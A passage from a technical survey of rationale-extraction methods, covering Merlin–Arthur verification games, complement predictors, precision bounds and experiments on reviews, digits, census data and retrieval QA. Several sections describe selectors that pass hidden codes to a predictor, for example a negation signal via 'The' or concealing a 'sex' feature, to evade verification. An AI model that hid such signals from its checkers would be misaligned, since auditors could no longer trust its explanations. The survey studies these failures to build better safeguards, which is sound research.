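
Merlin shows a fish for class A and a fruit for class B, and Arthur answers accordingly. This works for the 12 pictures with a single item. It fails for the picture with six fruits, which belongs to class A but contains no fish. Morgana can show one of its fruits and make Arthur answer "B". The picture with six fish fails in the same way, so the failure rate is 2/14, or 1/7.

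Yet every fish and every fruit occurs in exactly one picture of each class, so each selection has a precision of 0.5 and carries no information about the class. Arthur can still classify 86% of the pictures, and this share approaches 100% as the number of kinds of fish and fruit grows. Without the two crowded pictures, a fish does prove class A, which is consistent with the theorem.

The example depends on the selector being able to show only items. The empty background distinguishes a picture with one fish from a picture with six, and Merlin cannot show it.

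### The quantitative bound

Asymmetric feature correlation, κ, measures how far a dataset allows this trick. Six pictures from class A and one from class B contain fish. Each fish appears in the class B picture and in one of the six class A pictures, so the ratio of its shares is 1 to 1/6, or 6. In general, κ is the largest average ratio of this kind over all sets of features and both classes. When κ is large, a set of features can cover nearly all of one class and very little of the other, even though each feature is equally common in both.

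The second constant, the relative success rate α, compares the two selectors only on inputs that contain a selection with which Merlin has convinced Arthur of a class. It is Morgana's success rate in arguing for that class on inputs from outside it, divided by Merlin's success rate on inputs from inside it. Morgana has to be about as good as Merlin at finding the same selections, but not perfect.

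With B for the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller, the theorem says:

average precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κ/α) · ε_s / [1 − ε_c + (κ/α) · ε_s / B]

Most of the formula follows from counting how often Merlin's successful selections occur in each class. They occur in at least a fraction 1 − ε_c of inputs from their own class. A perfect Morgana could use any of them in the other class, so they occur in at most a fraction ε_s of its inputs. With balanced classes, an input that contains at least one of these selections therefore comes from the wrong class with probability at most ε_s / (1 − ε_c + ε_s). This bound applies to the whole set of selections, such as "any fish". The factor κ converts it into a bound for individual selections, and 1/α allows for a Morgana who misses some of these selections. The separate ε_c covers inputs on which Merlin fails.

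Suppose that the completeness error is 0.05, the soundness error is 0.02, and α and B are 1. If κ is also 1, the precision is at least

1 − 0.05 − 0.02 / (0.95 + 0.02) = 0.93

The guarantee weakens as κ grows:

| κ | Precision at least | Information at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.63 bits |
| 6 | 0.84 | 0.36 bits |
| 39 | 0.50 | 0 bits |

For the fish and fruit, both errors are 1/7 and κ is 6, which gives a lower bound of 0.36 on precision. The true precision is 0.5, so the bound holds. Setting κ to 1 would give a false bound of 0.71.

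A low α can have the same effect. In another constructed dataset, Merlin argues for one class by showing pixels whose values add up to a fixed number. Pictures of the other class contain the same pixels among many others, so the pixels are uninformative. To fool Arthur, Morgana would have to find which of the many pixels have the right sum, which is an NP-hard problem. Arthur classifies perfectly, and a Morgana with limited computing power does not find the pixels that would fool him.

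### The same trick against a complement predictor

Complement control also fails on the fish and fruit example. In a picture with one item, the selector shows the item and the complement is empty, so the complement predictor has to guess. The complement contains items only in the two crowded pictures. The complement predictor is right on 57% of the pictures, while the predictor that receives the selections is right on 86%. With more kinds of items, these figures approach 50% and 100%. Any information bound for the three-player game of Yu and colleagues would therefore also need κ.

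Wäldchen and colleagues add a second counterexample, in which the selector uses the word "The" to signal a negation. Four equally common reviews are enough to show how it works:

| Review | Label | Rationale | Complement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The film was truly good | Positive | The words "good" | The film was truly · |
| The film was not good | Negative | The words "The", "good" | · film was not · |
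| The film was truly bad | Negative | The words "bad" | The film was truly · |
| The film was not bad | Positive | The words "The", "bad" | · film was not · |

Every rationale consists of words that occur together in one positive and one negative review, so its precision is 0.5. The four rationales are all different, though, so the predictor can learn which label each one stands for. Each complement occurs once with each label, so the complement predictor can only guess. H(Y|R) is 0 and H(Y|Rᶜ) is 1 bit, which is the largest possible margin. By the three-player optimum theorem, this selection is a global optimum if it fits the budget, just like an honest one that shows "truly good" and "not good".

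Taking κ into account does not help in this case, because κ multiplies the adversary's success in the Merlin–Arthur bound, and the complement predictor's success here is zero.

Morgana, by contrast, defeats the code completely. She can select "The" and "good" from "The film was truly good", which the predictor takes for a negative review. She can select "good" alone from "The film was not good", which the predictor takes for a positive one. She can mislead it in the same way on the other two reviews. She cannot produce "not good" from a review that says "truly good", so only the honest selection is safe from her.

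Assuming that words or items occur independently within each class, as the class-wise theorem requires, would exclude both counterexamples, because features that are uninformative individually could not then determine the label together. But every negation in real text violates this assumption. Alternatively, one could forbid selections that encode the label in the sense of Puli and colleagues. Seeing "good" selected and "The" left out would then give the predictor no more information about the label than the word "good" itself, and an accurate prediction would require informative words. The three-player loss does not enforce this restriction.

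Wäldchen and colleagues do not expect the negation trick to be common in practice. They also note that its rationales overlap considerably with informative ones, so a more careful objective might rule it out.

### Informative selections and complete ones

The Merlin–Arthur bound concerns only the selected part. In the earlier comments, "moron" and "jerk" each prove an attack. If Merlin always shows "moron" and leaves "jerk" in the complement, Arthur recognizes every attack, and Morgana finds neither word in a harmless comment. For attacks, both errors are then 0 and the precision is 1, even though the complement also proves the label. Adding "jerk" to the selection would not change any term in the bound or the training loss.

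The two adversaries therefore catch different faults:

| Selection | Does complement control penalize it? | Can Morgana exploit it? |
|---|---|---|
| First word for one label, last word for the other | Yes | Yes |
| "The" as a sign of negation | No | Yes |
| All the evidence, plus a positional cue that is all the predictor uses | Only through the gaps | Yes |
| "Moron" without "jerk" | Yes | No |
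| Both insults | No | No |

The third row shows the hidden cue that Zheng and colleagues describe. Morgana can send the cue without the evidence, so a predictor that relies on the cue alone will give the wrong answer.

Wäldchen and colleagues write that the best selection under complement control contains all the features that are sufficient to decide the class, while their own game captures only the necessary ones. Their claim about complement control fits the two insults, each of which is sufficient, as long as the budget allows both and the margin is wide enough to require them. It does not hold in general, because an optimal selection in the four film reviews can leave out "not", and the words it shows are not sufficient for a reader who has not learned the code.

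The second half is harder to defend. The comment would still be an attack without "moron", so the word is not necessary in the usual sense. High precision means that a selection is sufficient. Complement control comes closer to testing necessity, since it tests whether the label becomes unpredictable once the selection is removed. "Enough evidence" and "all the evidence" would describe the two aims better.

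### Experiments with digits and census data

To check the bound, Wäldchen and colleagues needed data simple enough for the same selection to occur in several inputs, so they used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, restricted to the pairs 2 and 4 or 6 and 9. Merlin and Morgana were either neural networks or optimizers that searched for the best pixels in each picture. The Merlin optimizer needs the correct label because the loss it minimizes depends on the label.

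They estimated the true precision by looking for other images that contained the selected pixels. One selection from a 4 occurred in 13 images, all 4s, and one from a 2 occurred in 16 images, all 2s. With α and κ treated as constants close to 1, the bound stayed below the measured precision throughout, close to it for larger selections but far below it for very small ones. This drop was partly because Arthur tended to give up on one class, and the bound uses the error of the worse class.

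In a test with five digits and no Morgana, Arthur's error stayed low even when Merlin could show only a few pixels. The pixels themselves became uninformative, but Merlin's choice of which ones to show conveyed the digit. With Morgana and a soundness error below 0.05, this hidden communication fell to zero, and Arthur made more errors when the selections were small.

The census experiment imitates an employer who hires only men and wants to hide this. Arthur has to predict a person's sex from a single entry in their record, and Merlin receives a penalty β for showing the entry "sex". The researchers first removed marital status and relationship, which nearly reveal a person's sex.

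- Without Morgana and with β at 3.5, Merlin hid "sex" and used a code, showing education for men and working hours for women.
- With Morgana and the same penalty, Merlin went back to showing "sex".
- With Morgana and β at 10, Merlin hid "sex" again, but accuracy fell to 45%, which ended the discrimination.

Common methods for explaining a trained classifier did not offer this protection. Classifiers trained to keep "sex" out of the explanations produced by six such methods all still predicted sex with over 98% accuracy.

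When "marital status" and "relationship" stayed in the data, Merlin could hide "sex" and still reach 71%, mostly by showing "relationship". This is consistent with the theory, because relationship is informative about sex. The guarantee makes the basis of a decision visible, but someone still has to judge whether that basis is acceptable.

### Constants that nobody can measure

An auditor can measure ε_c and ε_s, with some sampling error. With 1,000 test inputs per class, a 95% confidence margin adds 0.047 to each, which lowers the bound from 0.93 to 0.83. No comparable procedure exists for κ on real data. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that κ cannot exceed the number of possible selections in one input, but this limit is rarely useful. A 100-word review contains 100 one-word rationales and about 17 trillion ten-word rationales, and a κ of just 100 lowers the bound in the example to 0.27.

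They argue that a large κ may do no harm if Merlin cannot find the features that exploit it. *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection* (Wäldchen, 2023) proves part of this by showing that it is NP-hard to find the least informative selections that still meet given levels of completeness and soundness. Under a further conjecture, even a good approximation is intractable. Wäldchen cautions that this does not rule out deception, because the result describes the hardest datasets, and the trick is obvious in an easy one such as the fish and fruit.

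The theorems also assume two classes and a single correct label for every input. In *Neural Concept Verifier*, Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2025) extend the bound to many classes by setting each class against all the others. Their selectors choose from concepts that another network has extracted from the image, because games over raw pixels scale poorly. They state that κ and α cannot in general be estimated from data, and they use the theory as motivation without reporting the bound.

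Comment moderation raises a different difficulty, because no short excerpt from a harmless comment can prove that the rest contains no attack. If Arthur accepts harmless excerpts as proof, Morgana can fool him with ones from comments that do contain attacks. If he does not accept them, completeness for harmless comments is close to zero. The two-class bound is useless either way. The single-class definitions in Wäldchen's 2023 paper suit this task better, since Merlin then has to prove only that a comment contains an attack.

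### Language models and retrieved documents

*Bounding Hallucinations* (Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues, 2025) applies the game to text. Arthur is a language model that answers questions from a retrieved document. To find out which sentences matter, the method hides them one at a time and records how the probabilities of Arthur's answers change. Merlin then hides sentences to favour the correct answer, and Morgana does so to favour a wrong one. Each hides 60% of the document. Arthur trains to answer correctly from the full document and from Merlin's version, and to either answer correctly or reject the question when given Morgana's.

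The table compares soundness after ordinary fine-tuning and after Merlin–Arthur training, counting only questions that the model can answer from the full document.

| Model | SQuAD2.0 | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 84% → 96% | 26% → 90% | 91% → 91% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78% → 97% | 28% → 92% | 95% → 93% |
| Qwen3-4B | 84% → 98% | 24% → 92% | 92% → 85% |

The gain is largest on HotpotQA, which has no unanswerable questions that could teach an ordinary model to abstain. Completeness there fell by 5 to 8 points, and accuracy on full documents rose slightly. On TriviaQA, soundness did not improve.

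The information guarantees are less convincing. Deiseroth and colleagues assume that κ and α are about 1 without measuring them. Their guaranteed-information scores also do not follow from the error rates printed beside them. For the smallest model before training on SQuAD2.0, their formula gives 0.47 from completeness of 98% and soundness of 89%, but the table lists 0.

A later article by Parcalabescu, also titled *Bounding Hallucinations*, reports a test on German legal case files. In 22 of 100 items, the file did not settle the question. A model trained with the game recognized 20 of these, while the same model without that training recognized 11. This is good evidence that the training teaches a model to abstain, though each model answered each item only once.

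The theorem implies that a weak Morgana makes the bound too optimistic when α is assumed to be 1, although the article also claims that she can only make it too pessimistic. Suppose a strong Morgana would fool Arthur on 10% of inputs, but the one used in the test fools him on only a fifth of those. The measured soundness error is then 0.02, and with a completeness error of 0.05 the evaluator reports a precision of at least 0.93. With the correct α of 0.2, the bound is 0.85.

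## Later designs that drop or replace the complement predictor

The complement predictor encourages the selector to include all the evidence, but it requires an extra network and, in its original form, noisy training on sampled masks. Later designs are meant to be simpler. One uses a single model for every role, another trains the selector on the complement alone, and a third doesn't use the complement and instead attacks the predictor.

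### One model in three roles

Brinner and Zarrieß published their rationalized transformer predictor in November 2024 and revised the paper in August 2025. The model is a version of BERT, a pretrained language model, that classifies a text and marks the evidence in one pass. Training on a text works as follows:

1. The model reads the full text. It outputs a probability for each class and a soft mask for each class, which gives every word a value between 0 and 1.
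2. For each correct class c, the mask splits the text into a rationale and a complement.
3. Both go back through the same model.
4. The mask changes so that the model predicts the label from the rationale but gives class c a low probability on the complement.

Because the mask is soft, it fades words out instead of deleting them. With b for an uninformative background, such as the vector that stands for padding, the two texts are:

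Rᵢ = zᵢ · Xᵢ + (1 − zᵢ) · b

Rᶜᵢ = (1 − zᵢ) · Xᵢ + zᵢ · b

No step involves a random draw, so ordinary gradient descent can train the mask. Its main loss is

L_rat + max(p(c|Rᶜ) − α, 0)

where α is a threshold below which the complement incurs no penalty. Training holds the model's weights fixed in step 3, so it can lower this loss only by changing the mask that step 1 produces. The classifier itself trains on full texts and never on altered ones. It does share most of its weights with the mask, so mask training may still affect it indirectly.

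Words influence their neighbours' mask values. For each word i the model outputs a score wᵢ and a spread sᵢ, and the mask value of word j is

zⱼ = σ(Σᵢ wᵢ · exp(−d(i, j)² / sᵢ))

where d is the distance in words and σ the sigmoid. A penalty pulls every spread towards 3. At that spread, a word with a score of 4 adds 4 to its own total, 2.9 to that of each neighbour, 1.1 to words two places away and 0.2 to words three places away. The mask therefore tends to cover whole phrases, as human annotators do.

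The length penalty is mild. With the weights that Brinner and Zarrieß list, raising the average mask value from 0.2 to 0.5 adds about 0.13 to the loss. Lowering the complement's probability for class c by 0.1 reduces the loss by 0.5, as long as that probability is above the threshold. In the game of Yu and colleagues, a tight budget can force evidence to stay in the complement, but here the mask grows beyond the budget instead.

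### Results on film reviews and biology abstracts

Brinner and Zarrieß tested the model on 2,000 film reviews and on 954 titles and abstracts from invasion biology, the study of species that spread outside their native range. The task for the abstracts is to identify which of ten hypotheses a paper addresses. Some papers address several, so a separate mask for each class is useful.

In the table, agreement is the F1 score against human annotations when each method selects as many words as the annotators marked. Comprehensiveness, the deletion-based score, is measured here as the average drop in the correct class's probability after deleting the top 5%, 10% and so on up to 95% of words. The "post-hoc" row gives results for an ordinary classifier explained with Shapley value sampling, which estimates each word's contribution by adding words in random orders.

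| Method | Reviews, classification F1 | Reviews, agreement | Reviews, compre­hensiveness | Abstracts, classification F1 | Abstracts, agreement | Abstracts, compre­hensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | – | 0.312 | 0.238 | – | 0.222 | 0.191 |
| Post-hoc | 0.965 | 0.426 | 0.827 | 0.776 | 0.320 | 0.587 |
| Two-player | 0.930 | 0.508 | 0.210 | 0.753 | 0.270 | 0.367 |
| Three-player | 0.955 | 0.465 | 0.354 | 0.703 | 0.286 | 0.472 |
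| Class-wise | – | 0.376 | – | – | 0.280 | – |
| Single model | 0.975 | 0.544 | 0.851 | 0.777 | 0.416 | 0.697 |
| Trained on human rationales | 0.980 | 0.626 | 0.638 | 0.730 | 0.509 | 0.396 |

The single model classifies about as well as an ordinary classifier, and Brinner and Zarrieß attribute its slightly better performance to variation between training runs. Its rationales also match the annotators' more closely than those of any other method that did not train on human rationales. However, the researchers used human annotations to choose which saved version of each model to test.

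The weak point of Brinner and Zarrieß's method is sufficiency on the abstracts. Keeping only the top-scoring words lowered the correct class's probability by 0.088 on average, compared with 0.017 for the three-player model. They explain that selecting a few telling words scattered through a text scores best on this measure, whereas their mask favours long phrases.

They report no ablations, so it is unclear how much the complement term contributes. The most useful comparison is with MaRC, an earlier method of theirs that shapes its masks in the same way but optimizes each text's mask separately. On the film reviews, its agreement was 0.423. A network trained to imitate MaRC's masks reached 0.534, almost as high as the single model. Much of the improvement in agreement may therefore come from learning masks across many texts, which averages out individual quirks.

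### Evidence that the classifier does not recognize

Training on complements forces a network to use weaker clues, which a classifier trained only on full texts has little need to learn. If the classifier relies on "moron" and ignores "jerk", as in the earlier example, a mask that selects only "moron" incurs no penalty.

The classifier may also misjudge complements because, as *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) notes, removing or masking text can produce inputs unlike those a model was trained on. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* partly accounts for this by comparing each score with the score for a completely uninformative input, but it also relies on a fixed classifier.

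The comprehensiveness score of 0.851 on the film reviews shows another problem. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, the correct class had an average probability of at most 0.149 after deletion. If half the reviews are positive and the two class probabilities add up to 1, a model that gives the same output for every complement will average exactly 0.5. To average 0.149 or less, the model must assign many complements to the opposite class. These complements are still informative, because a new predictor could learn to reverse the signal and recover the label.

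This probably happens because the mask for "positive" removes praise and leaves the complaints. This lowers the loss whenever α is below 0.5, because a complement that reveals nothing still incurs a penalty of 0.5 − α. The post-hoc method scores 0.827 on the same reviews, so the effect is not unique to the single model.

As with any deletion-based score, a high value shows that this classifier depends on the selected words, but the data may still contain other evidence. The two-player and three-player scores are not directly comparable, because those predictors were trained only on rationales.

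Dependence on the selected words is the right thing to measure for an auditor who wants to know what drove a particular classifier. But the auditor can no longer certify that the other words had no effect, because the single model classifies from the full text and any word outside the rationale may have influenced the result.

### When the clue is only a correlate

A well-trained complement predictor has the opposite weakness. It uses every clue it can find, including words that merely correlate with the label, such as "working" in the earlier sentence about a software company.

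Beer reviews make the cost easy to calculate. The 2024 paper by Liu and colleagues puts numbers on its example of brands that affect both appearance and taste. A beer's brand is good or bad with equal probability. Remarks about its appearance match the brand 90% of the time, and so do remarks about its taste. The appearance label depends only on the remarks about appearance and matches them 90% of the time. Praise for the taste then makes praise for the appearance 82% likely, so it predicts a positive label with a probability of

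0.82 · 0.9 + 0.18 · 0.1 = 75.6%

Suppose each review consists of remarks about appearance, remarks about taste and some neutral words. The uncertainties, in bits, follow from these probabilities:

| Text selected | H(Y\|R) | H(Y\|Rᶜ) | Gap | H(Y\|Rᶜ) − H(Y\|X) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral words | 1.00 | 0.47 | −0.53 | 0 |
| Taste | 0.80 | 0.47 | −0.33 | 0 |
| Appearance | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
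| Appearance and taste | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Selecting only the appearance remarks incurs no penalty with a margin of 0.3 bits, but falls short by 0.07 bits with a margin of 0.4. Adding the taste remarks then removes the penalty, even though they do not improve the prediction.

### Scoring the complement by how far the prediction moves

Liu and colleagues propose to train the selector on the complement alone. It maximizes

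KL(p(Y|X) ‖ p(Y|Rᶜ))

which measures how far the prediction moves when the rationale disappears from the text. The usual penalties keep the rationale short and in few pieces. One network supplies both probabilities and trains on full texts as well as complements, so unlike the classifier of Brinner and Zarrieß it does learn from what the selector leaves behind. No network receives the rationale, which means that the selector has no partner to send a code to.

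Their argument starts from the problem caused by correlates in the two-player game. If the selector begins with neutral words, switching to the taste remarks lowers H(Y|R) from 1.00 to 0.80 in the table, so training rewards the wrong choice and may get stuck there. Adding a penalty for correlates leaves taste attractive if the penalty is too weak and makes neutral words start to compete with appearance if it is too strong.

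The new objective avoids this trade-off. Once the appearance remarks are known, the taste remarks and the neutral words add no information about the label, so removing either leaves the prediction unchanged and the divergence at 0. The divergence rises only when the appearance remarks are removed. Taste remarks therefore count as noise, and training pushes the selection only toward the appearance remarks.

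The argument assumes that the selection is entirely noise, entirely correlates or entirely real evidence, but actual selectors choose individual words and can mix the three. With ideal predictors, the average divergence equals H(Y|Rᶜ) − H(Y|X), the last column of the table. H(Y|X) does not depend on the selector, so the selector maximizes H(Y|Rᶜ), the uncertainty about Y that remains given the complement. Adding the taste remarks to a selection of appearance remarks raises the score from 0.33 to 0.53. The taste remarks count as noise only while the appearance remarks are still in the complement. Once the appearance remarks are selected, only the length penalty keeps the taste remarks out of the selection.

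Redundant evidence can count as noise too. If a comment contains both "moron" and "jerk", removing either insult alone leaves the prediction unchanged, just as removing a comma does. A selector that starts from neutral words gets no reward until it removes both insults.

The objective also lacks the upper limit that the margin loss provides, so it can reward misleading complements more than uninformative ones until the network adapts.

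Liu and colleagues tested the method on beer reviews with correlated aspects and on hotel reviews. The table gives F1 scores against human annotations, averaged over five training runs, with about 10% of the words selected. MCD, an earlier method from the same group, selects a rationale whose prediction matches the prediction from the full text.

| Method | Beer, appearance | Beer, aroma | Beer, palate | Hotel, location | Hotel, service | Hotel, cleanliness |
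|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-player | 60.0 | 43.5 | 52.4 | 51.4 | 43.1 | 35.6 |
| MCD | 63.9 | 65.8 | 53.1 | 52.7 | 44.7 | 35.9 |
| Divergence objective | 65.7 | 68.1 | 63.5 | 54.4 | 46.3 | 36.6 |

Across selections of about 10%, 20% and 30%, the method has the highest F1 in 17 of 18 comparisons. The exception is hotel cleanliness at 10%, where a method that adds noise to the rationales reached 37.6. Most of the leads are small, unlike the 10-point lead on palate.

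If the length penalty is what keeps correlates out, a looser limit should reduce the advantage. On beer palate, the lead over MCD shrinks from 10.4 points at a 10% limit to 3.6 at 20% and 0.1 at 30%. But on the hotel reviews the lead is largest at 30%, so the evidence is mixed.

The comparison leaves out the three-player model, although it is the most closely related method. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that earlier methods used the unselected text, but say those methods did so for comprehensiveness and had to balance several objectives. A direct comparison would show whether dropping the rationale's own loss helps. The paper also doesn't report how well a new predictor could infer the label from the complements.

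### Attacking clues that the selection creates

Remarks about taste already predict the appearance label in the data, whereas a full stop predicts it only if the selector has started to use full stops as a signal. The 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues addresses the second kind of clue with the attacking selector described earlier, which selects text that makes the predictor give the wrong label.

Training alternates between updating the selector and predictor with the attacker fixed and updating the attacker with the other two fixed. With more than two classes, the attacker's wrong label is drawn at random, and the 50/50 target becomes a probability of 1/n for each of the n classes. The attacker has a length penalty so that its selections resemble rationales, but it may pick scattered words because meaningless patterns are often scattered.

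The attacker can copy a full stop from any review, but correlates in the data are harder to copy. In the example above, praise for the taste occurs in 75.6% of reviews with a positive appearance label and 24.4% of those with a negative one. By the formula that gave 0.94 for "excellent", the predictor's best output for such praise under attack is

(0.756 + 0.5 · 0.244) / (0.756 + 0.244) = 0.88

compared with 0.95 for praise of the appearance. The attack hardly weakens the correlate. Liu and colleagues are more hopeful about reviews that like a beer's appearance but not its taste. There the attacker will pick the complaint about taste, and the predictor learns to treat it as neutral. But their experiments cannot settle the matter, because they deliberately use a version of the beer data from which Lei and colleagues had removed the correlated reviews.

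Besides improving precision, the method raised recall in 11 of the 12 comparisons with the plain two-player model, for example from 86.7% to 95.9% on beer appearance with about 30% of the words selected. The loss has no term for the complement, so recall probably rose because the model selected evidence in place of words that formed meaningless patterns.

The attack also helped when Liu and colleagues added it to FR, the two-player model with a shared encoder. F1 rose in all twelve comparisons, by up to 6.9 points. With BERT as the encoder and about 10% of the words selected, F1 rose from 26.4 to 33.6 on appearance, from 34.8 to 40.5 on aroma and from 30.9 to 33.3 on palate. On two graph datasets, where the task is to select the nodes that determine a label, the gains over the two-player model were 3.6 and 1.4 points, but each method's results varied by about as much between training runs.

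### Large language models

Complement training does not seem to have spread to large language models. A limited search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found none trained with a complement predictor or a similar penalty on unselected text. In the Merlin–Arthur training of question-answering models, Merlin hides parts of a document but is not penalized for leaving evidence in them.

The attack paper compares its small models with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from 2024. Given two worked examples, Llama reached an F1 of 15.7 on beer appearance, 20.6 on aroma and 16.4 on palate. In one case it answered with praise for the taste when asked to judge the appearance. After fine-tuning on the class labels, it reached 60.2, 59.8 and 50.4, while the two-player model trained with the attack reached 57.8, 66.6 and 62.0 with about 10% of the words selected. The comparison is loose because Llama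 could choose the length of its rationales. Current models are also far more capable.

Both papers by Liu and colleagues suggest that selection games could also clean the data for fine-tuning larger models. A small selector would keep only the text that bears on the label, and the large model would train on that text. Neither paper tests the idea. If it works, correlates would matter even more, because any that the selector mistook for evidence would end up in the large model's training data.
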